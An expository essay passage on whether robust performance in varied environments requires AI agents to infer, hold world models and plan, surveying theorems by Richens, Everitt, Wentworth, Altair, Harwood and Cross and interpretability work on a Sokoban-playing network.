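The ideal for an agent that draws inferences is to be Bayes-optimal. Such an agent starts with the probability of each environment in the training distribution, updates these probabilities after every observation, and takes the actions with the highest expected return. Trying left and then adapting is Bayes-optimal in the three-action example.

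Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses. Each episode uses a new coin, and every bias from 0% to 100% heads is equally common. After seven heads in eight tosses, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%. If most training coins were nearly fair, the best forecast would be closer to 50%. A network that minimises its average prediction error over many coins should approach these forecasts without having Bayes' rule programmed into it.

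*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares meta-trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones on prediction tasks and on bandits, games in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Meta-training here means training an agent with memory on many tasks, so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. The meta-trained agents behaved much like the Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in that each kind could approximately simulate the other.

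This is stronger evidence of inference than a high score, since it concerns the agent's internal workings. However, the comparison with the exact ideal was possible only because the tasks were simple. Mikulik and colleagues also show that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of meta-training, so further training does not change it. This does not show whether training will reach such an agent in a harder task.

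*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports adaptation in a much more varied setting. DeepMind's agent AdA and a group of human players had several trials at each of 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Median scores rose with more trials for both, and AdA's rose at least as steeply as the humans' on most tasks, especially over the first few trials. More trials also improved AdA's score on more than 80% of the wider set of test tasks.

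AdA is a better example of generality than the bandit agents, but we know less about what inference it performs. Its improvement shows that it uses experience from earlier trials, but its tasks are too complicated for there to be a simple formula to compare it with. It might estimate the rules of each task, or it might have learned more specific habits, such as repeating what worked and changing what failed.

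### When caution is the best policy

Wide randomisation can also produce a policy that is too cautious for the environment where it is deployed. A walking robot trained on everything from carpet to wet ice might shuffle across carpet as if it could slip. The three-action example suggests several possible reasons for this.

The simplest reason for a fixed policy is a lack of memory. Suppose each of two risky actions gives a reward of 1 in a different environment and −2 in the other, while a third action always gives 0. Without memory, the best policy always takes the third action, even though it is not the best action in either environment. Merely combining the best policies for the two environments therefore cannot produce this policy. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar example in a proof.

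Memory does not help if experimenting is too risky. Suppose a wrong choice between left and right ends the episode, as a fall might. Over ten steps, trying left earns 10 in environment A and nothing in B, or 5 on average. The safe action earns 6, and its average remains higher however long the episode is. Chen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time.

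The number of possible environments also matters. Suppose there are ten levers and ten equally likely environments, and a different lever gives a reward of 1 per step in each. The safe action still gives 0.6. Trying the levers one by one wastes 4.5 steps on average, so it earns an average of 5.5 over ten steps. Even with perfect memory, the best policy takes the safe action throughout and earns 6. Over 100 steps, exploring earns 95.5 on average and playing safe earns 60. When episodes are short, more variation can therefore turn an adaptive policy into a cautious fixed one, which is the opposite of what the argument from variety to agency requires.

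This caution does not come from an aversion to risk, because, as *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out, Bayes-optimal agents maximise only expected return. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.45 instead of 0.6, such an agent would gamble on left or right in a one-step episode, even though it would get nothing half the time. These agents also treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities involved. Developers who want agents that are sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge have to train for this separately, which the paper does by changing the meta-training procedure.

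Training can also fail to find a good policy when the randomisation is too wide. Akkaya and colleagues trained several block-turning policies from scratch on fixed randomisation ranges, and training took longer when the range was wider. The policy whose range widened gradually learned much faster. They suspect that with a hard enough task and a wide enough range, a policy trained from scratch would never succeed often enough to learn. If a robot barely moves after such training, it may look cautious only because it learned badly.

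In the robot-hand experiments, wider randomisation ranges did not make performance worse overall. On the real block task, the policy trained with the widest automatic range averaged 32 successes in a row, compared with 16 for the next widest. Gradual widening, memory and frequent chances to try again all worked against excessive caution. A machine that breaks at its first mistake would be a much harder test because the policy could not try again.

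### What the adaptation is for

An adaptive policy has some of the features people associate with agency. The robot hand that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's Cube sometimes turned the wrong face by accident, turned it back, and resumed the original move. When it got stuck, it often changed its grip and tried again. It could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone poked it with a toy giraffe.

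But the goal came from outside the policy. The Kociemba solver, which is ordinary software, computed how to solve the cube, and the policy received one flip or turn at a time. The researchers usually measured success by starting with a solved cube and having the hand scramble it, which was as difficult as solving it and easier to set up. The policy was goal-conditioned and had no preference for a solved cube. Peng and colleagues' puck-pusher was also goal-conditioned, and received a new target position in each episode.

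The policy also seems to have inferred only what its task required. The cube's size was easy to read from the policy's memory, but its mass was barely detectable, at 50 to 60% accuracy. The block-turning policy stored more about mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest this is because it tossed the block around, which required the right amount of force, while the cube policy moved more deliberately.

It is also unclear whether the hand ever moved in order to gain information. In the three-action example, a first move to the left is partly an experiment, and its value depends on how the agent will use the result. The hand could have gained its information as a by-product of ordinary attempts to flip the cube. Distinguishing experiments from by-products would require a situation where the most informative movement differs from the one that makes the most immediate progress.

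Randomisation selected for inference here, not just for insensitivity to variation. The policy inferred how its hand and the cube behaved, and used this for whichever move it was asked to make. An estimate of the cube's size would also have been useful if the researchers had rewarded the policy for throwing the cube.

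## Whether robust performance requires a model of the world

The policy that turned the Rubik's cube seems to have stored only the information its task required. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, every system that performs well in varied conditions must contain a world model. In the two main ones, an observer can calculate how the world works from the choices an agent makes in many different conditions, so the agent's policy must contain that information.

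### Working out causes from a doctor's decisions

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. For example, infection may cause inflammation, which may cause pain. A causal model combines this graph with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside. Infection and pain tend to occur together, but it takes a causal model to predict that curing the infection relieves the pain and that a painkiller does not affect the infection.

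Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with low enough regret under a wide range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They assume the agent knows which intervention occurred and makes a single decision without retraining. An agent that has to detect the intervention itself faces a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.

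An invented case illustrates the idea of the proof. A doctor decides whether to give a drug to everyone on a ward but cannot see who has inflammation. The drug is worth 3 points to a patient with inflammation and −1 to anyone else, because of its side effects. Infection leads to inflammation in 60% of patients. An observer knows the point values but not the 60% figure.

If every patient has the infection, the drug is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 points on average, so the doctor gives it. If an earlier treatment has removed all inflammation, the drug costs a point per patient, and the doctor withholds it. On a mixed ward where a share q of the patients come from the first group and the rest from the second, the average value of the drug is

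1.4q − (1 − q) = 2.4q − 1.

This is positive when q is above about 0.417, so a perfect doctor switches at that point. If the unknown probability is p, the switch comes at q = 1/(4p). The observer can therefore vary the mixture, see where the decision changes, and work out that p is 0.6.

The observer can then replace the infected patients with people who have no infection. If the switch now comes at 0.833, 30% of uninfected people have inflammation. Infection raises the probability from 30% to 60%, so it must be a cause of inflammation. The doctor's yes-or-no decisions about one drug are enough to reveal a causal link between two conditions that the doctor cannot see. The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the outcome and works back through their causes until it has recovered the graph and all its probabilities.

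The observer's estimate of p is less precise if the doctor is imperfect. If the doctor's regret can be up to 0.1 points per patient, the switch can come anywhere from about 0.375 to 0.458, which puts the estimate between 0.55 and 0.67. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret. Weak causal links can also go undetected. If infection raised the probability of inflammation only from 58% to 60%, the observer could not tell whether it had any effect. The recovered graph may omit such links, but it does not include false ones.

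The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret. The regret grows in proportion to the model's errors.

They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a decision with two options and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. Even when the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in expected value between the options, the method found the direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. But they did not train this agent. They calculated the best decision in each case and had the agent choose at random whenever the worse option was within the regret limit.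 So the experiment shows that an agent's decisions can reveal causal structure even if it sometimes chooses the worse option, but it provides no evidence about what training produces.

### When one policy is best everywhere

The theorem assumes what Richens and Everitt call domain dependence: no single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables. If the drug helped every patient, the doctor would give it on every ward, and the observer would learn nothing about infection or inflammation. Similarly, a wall-follower's success in loop-free mazes doesn't show whether it has a map.

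The assumption also fails when the agent can see everything that directly affects the outcome. A doctor who can see inflammation will give the drug to exactly the patients who have it. This policy is best on every ward, no matter how common inflammation is or what causes it. In this setting, an agent needs causal knowledge only to make up for what it cannot see.

Domain randomisation often varies factors that barely affect the best policy, such as the textures in Tobin and colleagues' simulator. Adding more textures would not bring their networks closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions.

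Even with domain dependence, the theorem requires the agent to have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, and also when it loses some of its inputs. A local intervention alters a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or by moving an object a set distance. Training environments usually cover only a small part of this very large range of changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still need some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

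The regret limit also applies to each intervention separately, whereas training usually improves average performance, which depends little on behaviour in rare environments. Nayebi's theorems assume low average regret, so they are closer to ordinary training in this respect.

An agent may also be unable to learn a causal model, even if it would score better with one. Suppose a program trains on millions of patient records that show who had an infection and who had inflammation. In general, the same records could arise whether infection causes inflammation or the reverse. More records of the same kind would not resolve this, so no training method could guarantee low regret under interventions on both variables without further evidence or assumptions. Varied environments can supply that evidence. If infection becomes more common in one hospital and inflammation rises with it, the program has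 a clue about which causes which.

Varied environments can penalise a policy that lacks causal knowledge, and they can also make that knowledge learnable. Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation rely on the second effect when they compare environments to find relationships that stay stable across them.

The theorem also covers only decisions that don't change the environment in ways that affect the outcome. Most prediction and classification tasks meet this condition, but a robot that pushes a puck and then has to deal with its new position does not. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended it to agents whose actions affect the environment.

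### Working out probabilities from an agent's goals

A second theorem keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

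The agent is a goal-conditioned policy. A goal can have one step, such as reaching the kitchen, or several, such as reaching the kitchen, switching on the dishwasher and then returning to the charging point. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability.

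The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.8, and an observer wants to find out this number. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Move left first, then press the button on 25 occasions and have the door open at most k times.
- Move right first, then press the button on 25 occasions and have the door open more than k times.

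The agent cannot influence how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to choose the more likely alternative, and its first move shows which one it chose. "More than 19" has a probability of 62% and "at most 20" has a probability of 58%, so a perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 20. The observer therefore estimates the door's probability of opening as 20/25, or 0.8.

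With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent can choose the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. The switch could then come at 19, 20 or 21, which gives an estimate between 0.76 and 0.84. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state, an observer can recover all the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

If P is a transition probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

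|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Pressing the button 25 times requires a goal of depth 51, because the first move takes one step and each attempt takes two. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and a failure rate of zero, the maximum error is √(0.5/50), or 0.10. The table gives the maximum error for other depths and failure rates, again with P = 0.5.

| Goal depth | Attempts | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
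|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still encode accurate probabilities if it does this well on goals with thousands of steps. But at depth 11, an observer learns nothing about the probabilities from an agent with the same failure rate, because the error bound is 0.71 and a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

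The agent may not need information about rare events. If the button opens the door only 1% of the time, there is a 78% chance that it never opens in 25 attempts. A perfect agent therefore bets on "at most 0" openings, and the observer estimates the button's chance of opening the door as zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with a limited horizon or some failures need to learn only the more common transitions. A robot could therefore do well on all its goals and still lack information about a rare fault.

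The experiments tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. In this version, the agent chooses whether to bet on a run of successes or a run of failures. The door has about an 11% chance of opening ten times in a row, a 20% chance of failing once and a 4% chance of failing twice in a row. A perfect agent therefore prefers betting on one failure to betting on ten openings, but prefers ten openings to two failures. These two choices are enough to estimate the door's probability of opening as about 0.79.

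The researchers gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Testing the least experienced agents on much deeper goals hardly reduced the error, because their information was poor.

Every agent in the experiment failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition of a failure rate below 1 on every goal. The procedure still worked well, which suggests that low average failure may often be enough. But these agents, by design, learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates one.

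Richens and colleagues present the theorem as a reason to doubt Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model. They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to agents that can generalise to long tasks. The theorem does not cover Brooks's robots, which never had to choose between long sequences of steps on request, so they are not counterexamples to it, and it does not imply that they contained models.

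### Why immediate goals are not enough

The second theorem depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal about the next state without revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities.

Suppose a robot must open a door at its next step by pressing one of two buttons. If the left button works more often, the best policy is to press it, whether the probabilities are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. If both buttons work equally often, either choice is optimal at any probability. An observer who sees only the robot's choice cannot rule out a tie, and so cannot infer any limit on how often either button works.

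The doctor also made a single decision, but the observer could vary the mixture of patients until the decision changed, and in the button bets the observer could vary the number of openings. Both proofs need something the observer can adjust to measure the agent's information, and immediate goals in a fixed environment don't provide it.

Pursuing many goals can also require different knowledge from coping with many environments. Suppose a hospital records infection and inflammation once a day, and infection causes inflammation within hours. An agent that knows the probability of each possible record tomorrow, given today's record and treatment, knows enough to plan for any goal stated in terms of the records. But the same probabilities could arise if inflammation caused infection, so the agent might not be able to predict the effect of a new drug that removes only inflammation. Richens and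 colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. The extension to partial observability matters for domain randomisation because the agent usually cannot see factors such as friction. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem requires. The new proof uses goals that combine only two sequences, whereas each alternative in the original bets covers a huge number, since 25 attempts can turn out in about 34 million ways.

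For agents that act at random, Cifuentes's theorem requires a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent could flip a coin to choose between the two door bets and then play perfectly, which would succeed half the time whatever k is. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, its failure rate on these bets would be at most one half, yet an observer would learn nothing about the door from its choices. Below that limit, the observer can see which bet the agent chooses more often, but the guarantee is weaker. With P = 0.5, 25 attempts and a failure rate of zero, the maximum error is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that never acts at random.

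### How much information good performance requires

A different approach is to ask how much information an agent needs, without trying to recover a complete model. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Entropy measures uncertainty, also in bits. Five tossed fair coins have 5 bits of entropy before anyone looks at them.

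In a guessing game, five coins lie under cups, each equally likely to be heads or tails. A player chooses which coins to turn over and wins if all five end up heads. A player who can't look under the cups wins one game in 32, whatever they choose. Turning over an unseen coin leaves it just as random, so this player removes no entropy. A player who can look under three cups can make those coins heads, which removes 3 bits of entropy and wins one game in four. A player must remove all 5 bits to win every game.

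The Touchette–Lloyd inequality, named after Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, states the general limit:

entropy removed ≤ most entropy removable without looking + information about the initial state.

In the coin game, the first term on the right is zero. If someone wins every game, they must be getting 5 bits of information about the coins each time.

The conclusion changes if the rules let players place coins heads up instead of only turning them over. A player can then put all five heads up without looking and win every time. The first term on the right becomes 5 bits, so perfect performance is no evidence that the player has any information about the coins.

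A policy that performs equally well in varied environments may track the variation or be unaffected by it. Noise-cancelling headphones, for example, measure incoming sound and produce an opposing wave, while earplugs block a wide range of sounds without measuring any of them. Someone who knows only that it is quiet inside the ear can't tell which device is responsible. To infer that a policy has information about the variation, one has to know how well a policy that ignores the variation could do.

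The inequality applies to one step of control and to entropy, which is only loosely related to most goals. A player who always turns every coin to tails removes 5 bits and loses every game. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, instead study policies that maximise a reward over many steps. They consider environments with n states and m actions, in which the agent sees the current state and always takes the same action there. If all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, learning the optimal policy provides exactly

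n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment.

The proof relies on symmetry. With three states and two actions, there are eight possible policies. Swapping what the two actions do in a given state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is best provides 3 bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, and for several ways of adding up rewards over time.

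This is much less information than a full world model contains. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 transition probabilities that can vary independently, and an optimal policy gives only about 46 bits of information about them in total. A list of the best action in each state would contain these 46 bits but would not be enough to predict what any action does. Harwood and colleagues, unlike Richens and colleagues, assume success at only one task, so it makes sense that they find much less information.

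The result also depends on which environments were considered possible beforehand. If the same policy were best in all of them, as in the earplug case, learning it would provide no information about which one was real. This problem does not arise in the theorem, which assumes a range of environments so wide that every policy is best in at least one.

### The good regulator theorem and its repair

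Long before these results, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what became known as the good regulator theorem (1970). Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator here is anything that responds to a system to keep an outcome steady.

The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title. As Richens and Everitt point out, it shows only that some optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Conant and Ashby treat this mapping from states to responses as a model. But a regulator that gives the same response to every state would also count as a model, even though it contains no information about the system.

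Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In this version, the regulator receives information about the system and has to store a summary of that information before it receives its goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, an optimal regulator has to store everything the information reveals about the probabilities of the system's hidden states.

For example, someone might read a weather forecast in the morning and learn only in the afternoon what the day's activity will be. If the activity is always a picnic, they need to remember only whether to expect rain. If it could also be sailing or skiing, they need to remember the wind and the temperature too. With enough possible activities, they need to remember everything in the forecast that affects the probabilities of different kinds of weather.

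Wentworth's argument and the button bets both rely on a variety of goals. If the activity were always a picnic, varying the forecast would not have the same effect, because remembering one fact would be enough each day. This matters for robustness training because developers often vary the physics or appearance of a task but keep its goal the same. Such training may require a system to identify hidden conditions, but it does not necessarily require a model useful for other tasks.

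### What a system can do with the information

These results provide the best support for the third inference in the chain, from an adaptive policy to a world model. They apply regardless of how a system was trained or how it works inside. But they assume the system is already competent, and varied training does not always make it so. If an environment is too complex to model, or its causes can't be identified from the available data, the theorems imply that training will fail to produce the required performance.

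An agent can also have the information without using it to predict consequences. Suppose the doctor has a card for mixed wards like the ones above that reads "Give the drug if more than 41.7% of the patients are infected". The doctor can follow this rule without ever having heard of inflammation, but an observer who knows the value of the drug can work out from the card that infection causes inflammation 60% of the time.

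The same is possible with the button bets. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If every bet involves 25 attempts, a table could store the value of k at which to switch for each combination. A second table with about 400 entries could store which action to take in each state to reach any other. An agent with these two tables could make every bet in the proof correctly and carry it out as well as possible. The first table is roughly a list of transition probabilities in a different form, so the agent has a world model in the theorem's sense. But it looks up its actions without comparing their predicted outcomes.

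Such tables would not be enough for every goal of depth 51, because there are astronomically many such goals. Ruthenis's memory argument then applies, but it requires assumptions about compactness that are not part of the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Showing that agents use the model requires evidence about what happens inside trained systems.

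The results provide even less support for the claim that training selects for a fixed goal. Richens and colleagues assume a policy that takes its goal as an input, and their proof works by repeatedly changing that goal. Richens and Everitt assume a single known measure of success, so their theorem cannot show that training would create a goal. The converse of their theorem also implies that a causal model learned for one objective can be used for any other objective over the same variables. For example, a doctor who understands how infection causes inflammation can use this knowledge to cure patients or to harm them.

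## Whether robust performance requires planning

The doctor with the card makes good decisions by checking a threshold, without predicting what the drug will do. The agent structure problem is whether a system could behave like an agent across many environments in this way, or whether it must have agent structure, meaning a world model, planning and a represented goal. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in a short post in 2019, and *Agent structure problem*, a summary by Altair's research group Dovetail, explains why either answer would be useful. If agent-like behaviour does require agent structure, developers could work out from behaviour alone how agentic a system is. If it doesn't, there could be systems that perform reliably in a wide range of environments without agent structure, which the group expects to be less dangerous.

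### What would count as an answer

Wentworth set out his version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), after Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof. He claimed that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as the system gets larger or the selection gets stronger.

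Wentworth uses "search process" to mean general-purpose search, the kind that a route-finder runs for any destination. Here he adds that the search process must be a largely self-contained part of the system, which exchanges information with the rest only by receiving a goal and returning a plan. The world model is also a separate part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process.

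He gives no credit for proofs of behavioural equivalence, which show only that a system acts as if it had these parts. This excludes the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem. It would also exclude the theorems about causal models and transition probabilities, because a system can satisfy them with cards and tables. A look-up table that copies a planner's every move is behaviourally equivalent to the planner, so such proofs leave open the central question of which one selection would produce.

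The best argument for expecting robust performance to require planning came from Ruthenis, in the comments. To control something far away, a system has to offset everything else that might affect that thing, including disturbances the system has never met. An ordinary thermostat can cope with an open window, but one that had to keep a room at 20 degrees while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it would need to anticipate new kinds of attack, and fixed rules would eventually fail. Wentworth agreed that the problem statement should include this kind of robustness. Most robustness training is far less demanding, because varying a simulator's friction between 0.1 and 5, for example, doesn't involve searching for the policy's weaknesses.

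Other commenters proposed counterexamples. A virus makes millions of people cough without having a world model, but people develop immunity and vaccines, so a virus that doesn't evolve loses this effect. Natural selection is a harder case because it keeps producing organisms that reshape their surroundings, and it is unclear whether anything in the process counts as a model or a plan.

Wentworth would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. He also expects that some counterexamples would only show that the problem statement needed another condition. This approach is sensible for a research prize, but it makes the claim hard to refute, much like the claim that agency appears whenever environments are diverse "enough".

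### Filtering a population of policies

Altair's sketch in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) treats the question as one about filtering policies by performance. It takes a class of environments and a class of policies, and runs every policy in every environment for t steps. Each policy gets a single score for its performance across all the environments, and the filter discards policies that score too low. Altair then asks how much agent structure the remaining policies have.

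Whether robust performance requires planning depends equally on how hard the required score is to achieve and on the environments. If a policy can get full marks by choosing its first few actions correctly, the policies that survive selection need no internal structure. Altair asks for a diverse class of environments because simple rules such as wall-following would otherwise pass.

Requiring a high score across a diverse class of environments doesn't rule out look-up tables, because a table that copies a good policy gets the same score. Altair therefore adds a cap on description length, the number of symbols needed to write a policy down. As with the locked doors, a table needs a row for every possible history, so it soon becomes far longer than a program that works out its actions. No policy that fits in ten lines of code will do well in complicated environments, so Altair sets the cap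 no lower than the length of some policy that really is an agent.

The hoped-for theorem is a lower bound. Let A(π) be the degree of agent structure in policy π, perhaps running from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. Let ℓ be the policy's description length and ε its shortfall from ideal performance after t steps. The theorem would supply a function f such that

A(π) ≥ f(ℓ, t, ε) for every policy in the class.

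Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed could then calculate the minimum agent structure it could have. A function that is always 0 satisfies the inequality but gives no useful bound. Altair hopes for one that rises towards 1 as the run gets longer, the shortfall shrinks and the length cap tightens. He also acknowledges that a whole family of policies may perform perfectly without any agent structure, in which case no such function exists.

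Altair says this was not yet a conjecture, because most of the objects in it were undefined. In particular, nobody had said how to measure A. Dovetail's summary still calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture".

### How many tests rule out a table

Harwood made the length argument quantitative in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). Imagine a sealed box that takes in strings and returns the right answers. If it contains a table, that table must represent every input anyone has tested and the corresponding output. The entries can be short codes instead of full strings, but the codes must still be distinguishable from each other. With n tests whose inputs and outputs are all different, there are 2n entries, and even the most efficient code needs log₂(2n) bits for each. The table is therefore at least

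2n · log₂(2n) bits long.

For example, suppose the program in the box is 8,000 bits long. After 413 correct answers, the smallest possible table would be slightly longer than 8,000 bits, so the box can't contain one. If the box gives only yes-or-no answers, split evenly between the two, the tester needs about 650 correct answers, because repeated answers take less room to store. These figures leave out the part of the program that decodes the entries, so a real table would run out of room sooner.

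For a neural network, the parameters take the place of the program. A network with 1.29 million parameters of 32 bits each would have to pass about 987,000 distinct tests before this argument ruled out a table. A simpler check is to test the trained network on environments that were not used in training. Altair suggests something similar as an alternative to the length cap. Any table, however large, will lack rows for some of the histories in a big enough class of environments.

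A program that isn't a lookup table could still work in many different ways. Harwood discusses a program that squares the last digit of a number by extracting the digit and looking up its square in a list of ten. He counts this as really computing the function, since the first step captures something true about it. A commenter replied that almost all real programs mix tables and algorithms, and that it matters more which algorithm a program uses. I think the commenter is right where agency is concerned. The wall-follower is much shorter than any table and works in an unlimited number of new mazes, so it passes both of Altair's filters unless the environments include mazes it can't solve.

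### A first theorem about structure

Winter Cross has since proved a small result of the kind Altair wanted, in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. Cross treats a policy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads its history and goal one symbol at a time, then takes the action attached to the state it has reached. Cross defines a policy's robustness as how fast its total successes grow as the environments get larger.

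Suppose a robot works in a series of square rooms, each larger than the last, and has to get from any square to any other. A robot that always moves left reaches the target for 450 of the 9,900 possible pairs of starting and target squares in a 10-by-10 room, and for 495,000 of about 100 million in a 100-by-100 room. A robot that looks up its moves in a table with a million entries, and moves left when it finds no entry, does better in the small rooms. Once the entries run out, its successes grow no faster than those of the robot that always moves left.

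A policy is not a table if its successes grow faster than those of every single-action policy. Cross shows that such a policy takes each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. A finite-state machine can do this only by revisiting states, so it must contain loops leading to at least two different actions, whereas a table needs a loop only for its default action.

This result does infer internal structure from robust behaviour, using growth in the environments, but the structure is very slight. A thermostat that heats whenever its latest reading is low has loops of this kind, because histories of any length can end in a low reading or a high one. Cross says the result is far from showing that a policy is an agent, and suggests extending it to more powerful machines or making stronger assumptions about the environment.

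### Modelling and planning tangled together

A system could also plan without having the separate parts Wentworth describes. In the comments on his post, Alex Flint gives a recipe for turning an agent with a distinct world model and planner into one without them. The new agent starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Draw several possible models of the world at random.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
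3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models that fit better.

Suppose a courier must decide how many minutes to allow for a trip. The best allowance is 20 if a bridge is open and 60 if it is closed. Before the courier sees any traffic reports, the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, but the reports received are three times as likely if it is open. A courier who models the situation before planning calculates a 75% probability that the bridge is open. To minimise the average squared error, this courier allows 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 minutes.

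Flint's version might start at 45 minutes. It repeatedly picks one of the two possibilities at random and moves the allowance a little towards the best figure for that possibility, three times as strongly when it picks the open bridge. The opposing adjustments balance at 30 minutes. The agent arrives at the same plan, but its memory never contains the 75% or any other statement of what it believes about the bridge.

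A theorem saying that every robust agent has a separate world model would therefore be false without some further condition. The tangled agent is consistent with the weaker claim that robust agents choose actions by predicting outcomes, because it uses models of the world at every step. It still plans in the sense that matters for most arguments about risk, although a researcher would find it harder to locate and change the components of its plan.

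Flint suggests that efficiency might be the missing condition, since the tangled version generally needs more computation. If there are 500 possible models, an agent that separates the two jobs scores each of them once, while a tangled agent that draws ten models at each of 1,000 steps has to compute 10,000 scores. The first agent can also reuse its scores for the next goal, but the tangled agent has to start again. If it saved its scores, it would have a stored world model. Separation therefore saves the most computation when an agent has many goals to pursue in the same world.

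Flint gives an example in which the pursuit of efficiency leads to a separate model and planner. A computer sends out simple robots each day and copies the ones that collected the most resources, so the robots slowly improve. This process has no obvious model or planner. Engineers could speed it up by training a model to predict how well a robot design will do and adding a planner that searches for designs with high predicted performance. But nobody has proved that the most efficient agents must keep the two separate, and Flint suspects that doing so is only one of many arrangements that work.

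### Finding plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have looked for planning inside trained networks, most thoroughly in ones that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced DRC, a network that learns to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone, with no simulator to consult and no search procedure. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and the main version updates this grid three times before each move. After training on 900,000 levels, DRC solved 99% of new levels of the same type. Guez and colleagues judged whether it was planning by its behaviour. It generalised well, learned from relatively little data, and solved more levels when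 given extra time before moving. But a large set of heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside a DRC network. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence.

The researchers first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would step there later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stored for that square. Both did much better than probes given the board itself, so the network had computed information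 about its future moves.

The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when plotted on the board. Over successive updates, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first marked out an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

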